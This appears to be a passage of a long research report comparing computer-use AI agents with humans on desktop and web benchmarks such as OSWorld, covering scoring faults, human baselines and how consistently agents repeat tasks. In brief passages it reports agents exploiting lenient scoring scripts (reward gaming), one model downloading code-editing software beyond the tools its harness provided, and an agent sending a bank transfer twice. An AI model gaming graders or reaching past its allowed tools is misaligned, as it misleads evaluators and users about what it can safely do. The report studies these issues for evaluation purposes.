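One comparison by Bonatti and colleagues partly supports this. They tested their agent, Navi, with and without a list that Windows keeps of the names and positions of on-screen controls, mainly for accessibility tools such as screen readers. In the version of Navi that performed best, the list raised the success rate from 8.3% to 27.3% on coding tasks but only from 23.6% to 27.3% on web tasks, as expected if web pages already show the agent most of the labels it needs. On office tasks, the rate fell from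 2.3% to zero with the list, so missing labels can't be the main reason Navi fails there.

Sliders are a related difficulty, and WorldGUI-Agent failed on one that controlled brightness. They would probably hurt an agent most in media software and settings, but how much of the media gap they explain is unknown.

Familiarity from training is another possible explanation. Models have seen a lot of text about websites and common programs, and perhaps much less about VLC's conversion menu. Zhao and colleagues think this familiarity helps agents with Windows settings and files, but their results don't really support that. WorldGUI-Agent with GPT-4o completed 41.7% of the Windows meta tasks, about the same as in office programs, and only 11.2% of the augmented ones, its lowest rate in any category.

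The evidence that familiarity with a benchmark raises scores is better for small models trained specifically to use computers. *OpenComputer* reports that one of these, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, scored 52.3% on OSWorld but completed only 5.7% of *OpenComputer*'s tasks. Another, EvoCUA-8B, went from 46.1% to 10.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 68.3% of the same tasks, so most of them were feasible. The specialised models may have learned OSWorld's programs and kinds of task more than general software use, although harder tasks or stricter checks could also explain some of the drop.

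### Screen or command line

An agent can control some programs with code instead of clicking. *CoAct-1* (2025) describes an agent that can do both and completed 52.5% of the WindowsAgentArena tasks. On Windows system tasks it scored 83.3%, the same as the person tested. It used code most often for spreadsheets, work across several programs and direct control of the operating system. For example, an agent can create a folder with one line of code instead of finding the right menu.

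*GUI vs. CLI* better isolates the effect of the route, with 440 tasks in 18 applications. (CLI stands for command-line interface, where a user types commands instead of clicking.) The agents worked either entirely through the screen or entirely through a set of commands written for each application. Both routes had the same goals, starting states and scripts for checking the results. The command-line agents weren't allowed to edit files directly, since that would have tested general programming instead.

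The first two columns of results below are for GPT-5.4, and the last two are for GPT-5.5 before and after the researchers repaired the commands.

| Kind of work | GPT-5.4, screen | GPT-5.4, commands | GPT-5.5, commands | GPT-5.5, repaired commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 88.2% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Game development | 84.2% | 89.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Presentations | 78.1% | 9.4% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
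| Audio | 73.5% | 20.4% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Communication | 70.0% | 5.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 0.0% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Video and streaming | 60.5% | 36.8% | 60.5% | 86.8% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 5.1% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Graphics debugging | 51.2% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Visual design | 47.1% | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| 3D and engineering design | 46.9% | 61.2% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
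| Notes and references | 42.9% | 8.2% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| All 440 tasks | 59.1% | 24.3% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

GPT-5.4 did best on web tasks when it used the screen and completed none when it used commands. For 3D and engineering design, it did better with commands than with the screen. A ranking of software by difficulty therefore depends partly on which of these methods the testers allowed.

The main problem was missing or faulty commands. The original set could satisfy only 37.6% of the items that the scripts checked. After the repairs, GPT-5.5's success rate with notes and references rose from 22.4% to 81.6%, so its low score there had little to do with how hard that software is. The researchers used the same scripts to decide what to repair, so the last column is an upper limit that an agent couldn't expect to reach with unfamiliar tasks.

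How an agent operates the software can matter more than whether the task is visual. One design task requires a four-page diagram in draw.io, with each page named and containing labelled shapes. Every command-line agent completed it, because a command can add a named page or a labelled shape directly. The screen agents all failed because they drew the shapes one at a time and ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing.

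The researchers also sorted 80 of GPT-5.4's failures on the screen by their main cause. In 61% of them, the agent got the sequence of actions wrong, for example by skipping a confirmation or stopping too early. In the other 39%, it couldn't find the right control. The researchers acknowledge that these two causes are hard to separate, but the result suggests that unclear icons cause a minority of failures in a recent model.

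Models also differ within a category. Among the screen agents, GPT-5.4 completed 70% of the communication tasks, all of them in Zoom, while Claude Opus 4.7 completed 15%. Opus was ahead in audio and graphics debugging. Four of the six screen agents did best in the web category, but it was only fourth best for Opus.

### Work that crosses programs

Most of these results are for tasks in a single program, but much office work involves several. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 181 tasks based on the routines of 16 occupations, such as accountant and designer, and 78% of the tasks need more than one application. A typical task might involve copying figures from an Excel sheet into an email and sending it.

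The best agent, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, completed 20.4% of all the tasks. The paper describes results on multi-application work as below 21%, but this total includes the single-application tasks and some impossible ones. The results by level show a larger difference:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Success rate | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One application | 39 | 35.9% | 67.5% |
| Several applications, fixed sequence | 80 | 17.5% | 49.2% |
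| Several applications, with decisions along the way | 50 | 14.0% | 38.6% |
| Impossible tasks | 12 | 16.7% | not applicable |

On the two levels built around several applications, the agent completed 21 of 130 tasks, or 16%.

Tasks across several programs are usually longer, so *WindowsWorld* compared single-application and multi-application tasks of similar length. The success rate was 46.2% on the single-application tasks, which needed at least 10.9 actions on average, and 14.3% on the multi-application tasks, which needed at least 11.3. These percentages probably come from about 13 and 35 tasks, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, this is more direct evidence than the rough calculation for VLC, and it suggests that moving information between programs is itself hard for agents.

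The step limit may have lowered all the scores. Agents had 15 steps for single-application tasks, which took an expert at least 9.7 steps on average, and 25 steps for tasks at the next level, which took an expert at least 18.1 on average. An agent that wasted a few clicks could run out of steps on a task it could otherwise complete. Some of the models also had trouble with the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed none of the 181 tasks from screenshots alone, largely because it couldn't give accurate positions for its clicks. The results table doesn't include human scores, so it can't show whether the gap between people and agents is larger or smaller than in WorldGUI.

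*WindowsWorld* includes published OSWorld results for four agents, and all of them also did much worse when a task needed more than one application. The strongest agent's success rate fell from 87.2% on single-application tasks to 58.7% on multi-application tasks.

### Which differences persist in 2026

Browser tasks have gone from one of the weaker categories on OSWorld to one of the strongest. *Agent S* (2024) reports that its agent, running on GPT-4o, completed 21.7% of the Chrome tasks and 52.2% of the Visual Studio Code tasks. *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026) reports that an agent that learns from human demonstrations completed 91.3% of the Chrome tasks and 73.9% of the Visual Studio Code tasks. The agents differ, and the second had human guidance, so the comparison shows only that browser tasks haven't always been among the easier ones.

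Agents still did relatively poorly on spreadsheets and slides. *ShowUI-Aloha*'s agent completed 57.4% of the LibreOffice spreadsheet tasks and 42.6% of the presentation tasks, compared with 64.7% of the VLC tasks. It did even worse on tasks that involved several programs, completing 35 of 93, or 38%, a figure obtained by subtracting the single-program results from the total. In *GUI vs. CLI*, however, presentations were one of GPT-5.4's best categories, so the difficulty with slides may be specific to certain agents or sets of tasks. But in PPT-Eval, which had stricter marking, people outscored the best screen-operating agent by 35 points, which suggests that the difficulty is more general.

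Web tasks also look harder when they go beyond ordinary browsing. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) tested coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on 300 tasks in web applications. The best agent solved 62% of them. The highest success rate was 81.8% in communication, followed by 68.8% in analytics, 65.3% in design and media, 60.4% in productivity and 57.1% in business operations. Design and media, the closest equivalent to WorldGUI's weakest category, ranked third of the five. Much business software now runs in a browser, so the division between web and desktop tasks is less useful than it was.

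VLC no longer looks unusually difficult. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) tested five agents on 1,258 commands that blind people gave for using desktop applications, 92 of them for VLC. GPT-5 completed 52.2% of the VLC commands and 52.5% of all commands. Across all five agents, the rates were 46% for VLC and 45% overall. Because these commands came from people who wanted to use the software, they are a better guide to everyday requests than tasks taken from video-editing tutorials.

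In *CutVerse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that agents completed only 36.0% of video and audio post-production tasks, which required editing timelines, adding effects and aligning sound. The agents could usually find the right controls, but they had trouble staying on track during long tasks and lacked knowledge of how editors work.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GoldiBench*, separated the ability to operate editing software from the ability to judge what an edit needs. They built 500 tasks in five programs for editing photos, drawings and 3D scenes. Each task has a starting image and a target image, which the researchers made by applying a hidden set of edits. They posed the same tasks in three ways: with the tools and exact values, with the tools but no values, or with only the target. The results below are for agents that worked through the screen:

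| What the agent receives | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and exact values | 98.8% | 89.5% |
| Tools and target image | 13.7% | 32.7% |
| Target image only | 8.6% | 17.8% |

The first row suggests that the best current models can operate complicated media software almost perfectly when told exactly what to do. These two models, at least, would probably not have the trouble that WorldGUI-Agent had with the brightness slider. Weaker models still have difficulty with the controls. GLM-5.3, the best freely downloadable model in the study, completed 60.1% of the tasks with exact values, and several others completed almost none.

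The second and third rows show a different weakness. The scoring is based on how much of the colour difference between the starting image and the target the agent removes:

closeness = 1 − (difference between result and target) ÷ (difference between start and target)

An edit passes if its closeness is at least 0.75 and the remaining difference is no more than 4 units on a standard colour scale. For example, if the starting image is 8 units from the target, the agent has to get within 2 units of it. Agents often chose a sensible tool but applied too much or too little of it.

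The agents failed partly because they didn't check their results. In a version of the test where they wrote their edits as short programs, they could see the result and revise it up to three times. The two models stopped after the first attempt in at least 99.8% of runs in which they had the tools but no values. Requiring them to use all four attempts raised GPT-6.1's success rate from 19.0% to 50.4% and Claude's from 13.4% to 29.8%. WorldGUI-Agent also benefited greatly from checking each action, although the check here is of how an image looks rather than whether a click worked.

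Older results for GIMP, the image editor in OSWorld, fit the same pattern. *GoldiBench* found that 94 published agents completed, on average, 85% of the tasks that involved operating the interface, such as changing a setting, but 39% of the edits where the instruction didn't name a tool. OSWorld has only 26 GIMP tasks, so each average covers only a few tasks. But the distinction matters in practice, because 99% of the edit requests on a Reddit photo-editing forum named no tool.

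*GoldiBench* can't show how far agents are behind people at making these edits, because it didn't measure how often people succeed. People would find the edits hard too. One person judged finished edits by eye and rejected 3 of the 15 that matched the target exactly.

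## What it means for an agent to pass the human score

People led in nearly all the comparisons so far, but the best agents now score higher on OSWorld. When Xie and colleagues published the benchmark in 2024, people completed 72.36% of its tasks and the best agent completed 12.24%. By the summer of 2026, the best agents scored more than ten percentage points above the 2024 human result.

| Date | Agent | Success rate | Conditions |
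|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best agent in the original study | 12.24% | 15 steps |
| August 2025 | CoAct-1 | 60.8% | 150 steps, can write code |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% | 100 steps, can write code, ten attempts per task |
| February 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 100 steps, can write code |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | Screenshots, mouse and keyboard |
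| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | 100 steps, average of two runs |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 100 steps, average of five runs |
| July 2026 | Intelligence Indeed Agent | 90.2% | 100 steps, can write code |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 100 steps, one run |

Most of the later scores come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results as of 7 August 2026. The GPT-5.4 score is from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, and the Opus 4.8 score is from Anthropic's system card for the model, a document that describes its test results.

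The date when an agent first passed the human score depends on which results are counted. A startup called TheAGI Company reported 76.26% in October 2025, but the official board doesn't list that result. Two months later, Agent S3 became the first agent on the board to pass the human score, by a quarter of a point and with ten attempts at each task. Lenovo's HIPPO Agent was the first to pass it with one attempt per task. GPT-5.4 followed within weeks, and OpenAI announced that the model had surpassed human performance.

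GPT-5.4 beat the human score by only 2.6 points, though. With about 360 tasks on each side, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 6 points, so chance could explain the lead. The first agent on the official board to lead by more than the margin of error was Holo3, a model from H Company trained specifically to use computers.

Scores have changed little since then, at least for single models. In October 2026, Steel.dev, a website that tracks published results, listed 86.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 85.0% for Claude Fable 5. The Fable figure is Anthropic's average over five runs, one percentage point below the model's single run on the official leaderboard.

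### From a higher score to a general claim

It's tempting to conclude that agents now use computers better than people. Spelled out, the argument goes something like this:

1. The best agents score well above 72.36% on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of the benchmark.
2. People would still score about 72.36% if they took OSWorld-Verified today.
3. The people and the agents worked under similar conditions.
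4. The scoring scripts judge people and agents equally well.
5. OSWorld's tasks are a fair sample of what people do with computers.
6. So agents now use computers better than people do.

The leaderboard is good evidence for the scores themselves. The other premises are shakier, and the argument needs all of them.

### Did people and agents take the same test?

The humans and the agents took different versions of OSWorld. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the benchmark's maintainers repaired it in July 2025. About ten people spent two months working on more than 300 problems that AI companies and other users had reported.

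Some of the problems arose because websites had changed their layouts, blocked automated visitors or removed the feature that a task relied on. Other faults were there from the start. One task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the original script didn't allow for both reasonable ways of treating the empty line between them. Another asks for a custom background in Visual Studio Code. The annotators had marked this as impossible, but agents found an extension that does it.

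Nobody seems to have retested people after the repairs. XLANG Lab gives human performance as about 72% "from our original study", and OpenAI's footnote cites the 2024 paper.

The people in the original study failed 102 of the 369 tasks. They would have needed ten more successes to match GPT-5.4's 75.0%, so if faulty tasks or scripts caused a tenth of their failures, GPT-5.4 had no lead. They would have needed 50 more to match Fable 5's 86.0%, so faulty tasks or scripts would have to account for about half of their failures to erase that lead.

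Half seems too many. The students took the test before it was published, so later changes to websites can't have lowered their score. Only faults present from the start could have, and even a fair test would still have included programs the students didn't know.

The sources disagree about how much the repairs changed the benchmark. XLANG Lab reports that it mainly changed the scoring scripts and reworded tasks only when it had to. But Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, found that the update changed most of the instructions and that the maintainers had since altered about another 10%. The old human score is a less reliable baseline for the current test the more the wording has changed.

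A new human baseline would take much less work than the repairs. The median task took a person about two minutes, so one person could complete the whole benchmark, including the slow tasks, in perhaps a week or two. Several testers would be better, and even a random sample of 100 tasks would be a big improvement on a figure from 2024.

### Steps, attempts and tools

The same agent can land on either side of the human figure depending on how the tester runs it:

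| Agent | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Screenshots at full resolution | 64.7% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic's revised harness in place of the official run | 72.1% | 78.5% |
| Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 | Ten attempts in place of one, with GPT-5 added | 66.0% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 steps in place of 15 | 42.9% | 62.9% |

Each of the first three changes raised an agent's score from below the human score of 72.36% to above it. Changing a single image setting raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score by 9.3 points, far more than GPT-5.4's lead over the human score.

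These changes are legitimate, and fixing a bug gives a more accurate measure of what a model can do. Anthropic found and fixed a bug in the tool its models use to zoom in on the screen, and raised the limit on how much a model can write per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens (pieces of words). When it retested its earlier models, it found that it had underreported their scores.

Developers have spent two years finding the settings in which their agents do best, but nobody has done the same for people. The human testers were students new to at least some of the software. An afternoon of practice with the GIMP image editor before the test might have raised their scores more than full-resolution screenshots raised GPT-5.3-Codex's.

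Agents, meanwhile, have become more familiar with this kind of test. The tasks have been public since 2024, and Epoch AI rates as medium the risk that they have leaked into training data. Steel.dev notes that TheAGI Company trained its agent on OSWorld's own virtual machines. Practice with the programs is legitimate for an agent that will later use them, but it means the comparison is between a practised agent and an unpractised person.

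The step budget probably favours people, who had no stated limit. Raising it helps agents only up to a point. CoAct-1 scored 39.8% with 15 steps, 56.4% with 50 and 59.9% with 100, but another 50 steps added less than a percentage point. With a budget of 100, then, the step limit causes few failures on tasks this short.

Multiple attempts are a bigger concern. Agent S3 made ten attempts at each task and kept one. A person who could do a task ten times and submit the best attempt would also score higher. This objection doesn't apply to the 2026 results in the first table, which all come from one attempt per task. However, those scores still don't show whether an agent would complete the same tasks again.

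The official board lists the Intelligence Indeed Agent, which scored 90.2%, as able to run code as well as click, and Claude Fable 5 as working without code execution. The 90.2% is therefore weaker evidence of an agent's ability to work through menus and buttons.

### What Epoch AI found in the tasks

Even an agent without a special channel for code can open a terminal window and type commands. Epoch AI looked at how much of OSWorld could be done this way. One reviewer went through every task, and a second checked a random sample.

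Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. In one of these, the agent must use the command line to force a frozen program to quit. In about another 30%, a short script can replace much of the clicking, for example by filling each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. Epoch AI also saw Claude Sonnet 4 download software for editing spreadsheets with code, although its harness had no tool for running code.

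So nearly half of the benchmark's tasks are a poor test of whether an agent can work a graphical interface. Even if Fable 5 completed all of those tasks, which make up 45% of the total, it must have completed about 75% of the rest to reach 86.0% overall, so scripts can't fully explain its score. The gap between Fable 5 and humans on the remaining tasks can't be calculated because the human success rate on them is missing.

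Most of the tasks are also simple. The median task takes six steps, where a step is a click, keystroke or text entry. A typical example is filling the background of an open image with green. About 12% of tasks take more than 20 steps and 5% take more than 50. One of the longest, at 104 steps, is to mark multiple-choice exams and enter the results in a spreadsheet. Epoch AI considers the tasks realistic, but most would be a small part of a larger job.

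Some tasks also depend on guessing what the instruction means. One instruction is to align the first text box on a slide to the right. This could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it, and on two of the slides the "first text box" is part of a group. One reviewer thought the task was hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended answer.

The students tested scored 72%, so ambiguity can have made them fail at most 28% of tasks. Epoch AI infers from this score that ambiguity affects no more than 28% of tasks, but the share could be higher, because people can correctly guess what an ambiguous task is asking for.

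Guessing well is a useful skill in an assistant, but an agent can also get better at guessing what OSWorld's annotators in particular had in mind, especially after training on similar tasks. Its score would then rise without any improvement in its general ability to use software.

Epoch AI reviewed the tasks in late 2025 and found serious errors in about 10% of them. In one, the reference answer to a calculation was 24.93, while the reviewers got 25.27. Another task asks for a car rental from the 10th to the 11th, but the scoring script requires noon for both days. Other errors let bad work pass. In one task, a user says a spreadsheet's cells are too big and asks to zoom out "a little bit", but the script accepts any lower zoom level, even one at which the cells are unreadable.

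These errors make scores near 90% hard to interpret. If a tenth of the tasks are invalid, an agent that did everything right would score about 90%, plus any invalid tasks it passed by luck. The maintainers may have since repaired some of the tasks, which would raise this ceiling. Either way, the last few points on the leaderboard may depend more on quirks in the scripts than on skill.

The test also keeps changing. About 10% of tasks use live websites. In one, the agent looks for a hotel on TripAdvisor, and the task's script checks exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign would make the task impossible. Corrections to confusing instructions, on the other hand, raise scores even when the agent hasn't improved. Scores from August 2025 and August 2026 are therefore only roughly comparable, and the human figure is older than both.

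### Wrong failures and wrong passes

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* estimates how often benchmarks are wrong when they score a run as a failure. In July 2026, the researchers took 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, 57 of them from OSWorld-Verified. Two AI models examined every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all the runs the models disagreed on.

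They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases, the agent had completed the task but the checker rejected the result. In the other seven, the task was broken. For example, one OSWorld task was about the battery level on a virtual machine that has no battery. Even on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of OSWorld, ten of the 57 verdicts (17.5%) were wrong.

The uncertainty range is 10.4% to 22.0% for the overall figure and about 10% to 29% for the OSWorld figure. The reviewers also disagreed with each other. Among the 104 runs they all examined, one reviewer considered 7.7% of the verdicts wrong and another considered 20.2% wrong.

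The audit sampled only failures, so it can't show how many passes were wrong. The 15.3% is the share of those failures that should have been passes. It doesn't mean that a benchmark's success rate is 15 points too low, because an agent that fails less has fewer wrong failures to correct.

Some simple algebra shows what both kinds of error do to a gap. Let t be the true success rate, a the share of real successes that the script rejects, and b the share of real failures that it passes. The recorded rate is then:

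recorded rate = t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b

If a and b are the same for people and agents, subtracting one recorded rate from the other gives:

recorded gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap

If the grading script wrongly fails 5% of successful attempts and wrongly passes 5% of failed ones, for both humans and agents, a true gap of 20 points between them would appear as 18. Error rates that are the same for both groups shrink the gap but can't reverse it unless the script is wrong more often than right. Otherwise, the script can create a false lead only if its error rates differ between humans and agents.

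The audit's OSWorld results allow a rough correction for wrong rejections. Eight of the 57 failures, or 14%, were successes that the script had rejected. Applying this rate to both scores raises Fable 5 from 86.0% to about 88% and people from 72.4% to about 76%, which narrows the agent's lead from 13.6 points to just under 12. People gain more because they had more recorded failures. Their true rate of wrong rejections is unknown and may have been higher, since they took the test before the repairs.

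Wrong passes would have to be common to explain Fable 5's lead. If the human score included none, about 16% of Fable 5's passes would have to be wrong to bring its true success rate down to the human level. That rate is hard to believe, because the audit of OSWorld-Verified in *Agentic Reward Modeling* found no wrong passes.

The scoring may still treat humans and agents unequally. An agent trained against scoring scripts is rewarded for whatever the scripts accept, including a zoom level of 10%. A student doesn't get that feedback and tries to do what the instruction asks. Auditing human and agent passes side by side would settle whether the scoring is unequal.

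### New tasks, without a human score

If an agent's score partly reflects familiarity with OSWorld, the agent should do worse on new tasks. Researchers at Nvidia built *OSWorld-Pro* with 305 new tasks, which they divided into 2,814 subgoals. On average, a task has about nine subgoals that depend on one another and uses 3.45 programs, compared with 1.34 programs in OSWorld. Some tasks run on less common versions of Linux.

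The main measure is the share of tasks in which the agent met every achievable subgoal. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, at 77.7%. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. That 7.7-point drop is fairly small given that the tasks are longer and the programs less familiar, so the strongest models can't have got their OSWorld scores mainly by learning its tasks.

Weaker models fell much further:

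| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 75.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 28.9% |

A model can evidently pass the human score on OSWorld and still be quite bad at using a computer. Both models beat the human score and are about 8 points apart on OSWorld, but they are 47 points apart on the new tasks. MiniMax M3 often missed the button it was trying to click, and it completed only 10.1% of the tasks on the unusual versions of Linux.

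The two columns differ in grading as well as tasks. OSWorld uses scripts, while *OSWorld-Pro* uses an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The judge agreed with human annotators on whether an agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, close to the 95.6% for a second human reviewer. But a task counts only if all its subgoals pass. If mistakes were independent of one another, a judge with 94.1% accuracy would get at least one subgoal wrong in about 42% of nine-subgoal tasks. The real share is probably lower, since mistakes tend to cluster in the same runs. Still, a two-point difference between the leading models means very little.

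The ranking also changes when subgoals are counted instead of finished tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol met 93.1% of the possible subgoals and Opus 5 met 85.6%, but Opus 5 finished slightly more tasks, 75.7% to 74.8%. When GPT-5.6-Sol failed a task, it must often have missed just one or two subgoals, while Opus 5 tended to either finish a task or fall well short.

*OSWorld-Pro* doesn't show whether agents are ahead of people on these tasks. The "human performance" row in its results is for people who judged the agents' runs. Nobody measured how many of the tasks people could complete themselves.

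*OS-Omni (2026)*, a benchmark of 300 long tasks on computers, phones and the web, includes human scores. All three leading models tested did better than people on Linux, but the best model result was 25.6 points below the human score on macOS and 33.5 points below it on iOS.

In *OS-Omni*, agents again lead humans on Linux, with new tasks and a new human baseline, so the lead isn't just a product of OSWorld's old human score. But it disappears on systems that far more people use. Agents have probably had more practice on Linux than on those systems, because it is free to copy onto thousands of virtual machines, while most people have had less. The results suggest that OSWorld's use of Linux matters more than Epoch AI expected, and that it doesn't understate what agents can do on more popular systems, as Epoch AI thought it might.

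### What a crossing does establish

The best agents very probably complete short tasks in Linux desktop programs more often than capable students who are new to those programs. Faults in the benchmark are unlikely to explain the lead of a model that scores 86%, because they would have to account for too many of the students' failures. The same lead was never established for GPT-5.4, which scored 75%.

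A good agent is now probably more likely to complete a task in such a program than an occasional user with ten minutes for trial and error. The result doesn't apply to people who know their software, and the students might have matched the agents after a few days of practice.

An average can also hide very uneven abilities. An agent may have a higher average than people because it knows obscure menu commands, yet still fail at something almost anyone could do. In one of the audited runs, on a benchmark of office web tasks, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times even though the page kept showing no results. In *OS-Omni*, an agent sent the same bank transfer twice. To measure how common these failures are, researchers would need to publish human and agent results for each task and count the tasks that people find easy but agents fail.

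Now that agents have passed the human score of 72.36% on OSWorld, it is no longer a useful target. OSWorld's maintainers have moved on to much longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, where the best completion rate listed in Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* is 32.0%.

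## Whether an agent succeeds again on the same task

Most of the scores that put agents ahead of people on OSWorld come from one attempt at each task. A single attempt can't show whether an agent would succeed again on the same task, which matters to anyone who wants to give it the same job more than once. An agent that scores 83% might complete the same 83% of tasks every time, or it might have an 83% chance on every task and fail different ones each time.

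A single success rate mixes three properties. Capability means an agent can complete a task at all. Consistency means it completes the task every time it starts from the same state. Robustness means it also completes the task from other starting states, such as an Excel sheet with the wrong tab open.

### Pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent has a probability p of completing a particular task, and its attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. All k succeed with probability p^k. Averaging over the tasks in a benchmark gives two measures:

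pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = average over tasks of p^k

With one attempt, pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary success rate. With more attempts, pass@k rises towards the share of tasks the agent can ever do, while pass^k falls towards the share it never fails. OpenAI researchers popularised pass@k in 2021 for testing models that write code, where a programmer can often try several answers and keep one that works. Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, which have to treat every customer correctly.

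Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how reliably they repeat a success. For example, imaginary Agent A has a 70% chance of completing each task, while imaginary Agent B always completes the same 70% of tasks and never completes the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 70% | 70% |
| Pass@3 | 97.3% | 70% |
| Pass^3 | 34.3% | 70% |
| Pass@10 | over 99.9% | 70% |
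| Pass^10 | 2.8% | 70% |

These are the two extremes, so an agent that averages 70% can have a pass^10 anywhere from 2.8% to 70%.

Nobody can observe p directly, so researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They estimate pass^k as the share of possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. This share is C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For example, if an agent succeeds in seven of ten runs, 35 of the 120 possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 for that task is 29%.

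### Repeated runs on OSWorld

In April 2026, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues published the most detailed study of how computer-use agents perform when they repeat a task. In their main result, Agent S3 running on GPT-5 solved about 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. It solved about 42% of tasks in some attempts but not others.

The rest of the study uses three attempts at each task. GPT-5 had an average success rate of 57.6% and completed 45.4% of the tasks all three times. If it had been equally likely to complete every task, like Agent A, it would have completed about 19% of them all three times. GPT-5 was therefore closer to Agent B. It consistently completed or consistently failed most tasks, but was inconsistent on a substantial number.

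The researchers looked at three possible causes of the variation: randomness, ambiguous instructions, and the agent choosing a different plan each time. The table shows the average success rate, followed by the share of tasks completed in all three runs.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 57.6% / 45.4% | 70.2% / 61.2% | 50.8% / 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 56.1% / 41.6% | 67.5% / 55.7% | 51.6% / 35.5% |
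| Clarified instructions | 68.1% / 57.6% | 73.1% / 67.3% | 55.5% / 38.2% |
| Retries, told only that it failed | 64.5% / 55.7% | 73.2% / 66.8% | 62.3% / 49.6% |
| Retries, told what was wrong | 73.0% / 63.2% | 77.4% / 70.6% | 72.7% / 63.4% |
| Clarified, with a plan from earlier runs | 71.0% / 61.8% | 71.3% / 63.2% | 56.7% / 43.5% |
| Clarified, with the plan revised once more | 72.5% / 65.1% | 73.0% / 66.2% | 56.3% / 42.4% |

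### Randomness in the model and on the screen

Language models normally pick each word partly at random. To make success more repeatable, the researchers turned this randomness off in three smaller models. The share of tasks completed all three times rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. When each model also had to follow one fixed plan, OpenCUA rose slightly further, to 18.8%, Qwen3-VL-8B returned to about its original rate, and UI-TARS-1.5 fell to 16.9%.

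Even without random word choice, all three models completed noticeably fewer tasks three times out of three than they did on average. This is partly because a computer never starts in exactly the same state twice. *GUI-HARVEST* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared OSWorld runs that began from identical resets. The first screenshots already differed in the clock, the notifications and the way the edges of letters were drawn. Later, a menu might open slightly sooner in one run than another. The agent bases each action on the latest screenshot, so a small difference can lead it to act differently. In one example, two runs matched for four steps, diverged at the fifth and got opposite scores.

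Yang and colleagues ran six models three times on all 361 tasks. Depending on the model, between 11.8% and 20.4% of tasks received a zero in at least one run and a positive score in another. The figure was 12.4% for GPT-5 and 12.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In three-run results from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, GPT-5's average success rate was 12.2 points higher than the share of tasks it passed in all three runs. A task with mixed outcomes can add at most two thirds of a success to the average, so at least 18% of tasks must have had mixed outcomes. The two studies differ in how they treat partial credit, and probably in their step limits. Three runs also miss many inconsistent tasks, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will pass all three runs about 73% of the time.

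To test larger differences in appearance, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues replaced two of the three ordinary runs with runs on desktops with altered wallpaper, icons, cursor size, dock position and time zone. The share of tasks completed in all three runs fell by 5.5 points for Claude, 3.8 for GPT-5 and hardly at all for Kimi, and only Claude's drop was statistically significant. On an unchanged desktop, that share was already 9 to 15 points below each model's average success rate, so cosmetic differences are probably a smaller problem than inconsistency between repeated runs.

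### Do clearer instructions make agents more consistent?

GPT-5 wrote the clarified instructions by reading each task's scoring script and rewording the request to include whatever the script required. People corrected 25 of the 361 reworded requests because 20 had made the task impossible and five had made it too easy. With the clarified instructions, the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed all three times rose by 12.2 percentage points.

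Most of this improvement came from the agent completing more tasks rather than from greater consistency. Its average rose by 10.5 points, while the difference between its average and its all-three rate shrank only from 12.2 points to 10.5. For Kimi, that difference grew.

Some of the clarifications also made up for faulty scoring. One request was for the addresses of five self-service machines, but the scoring script accepted only three. The agent failed all three runs with the original wording and succeeded in all three after the clarification changed the number of addresses to three.

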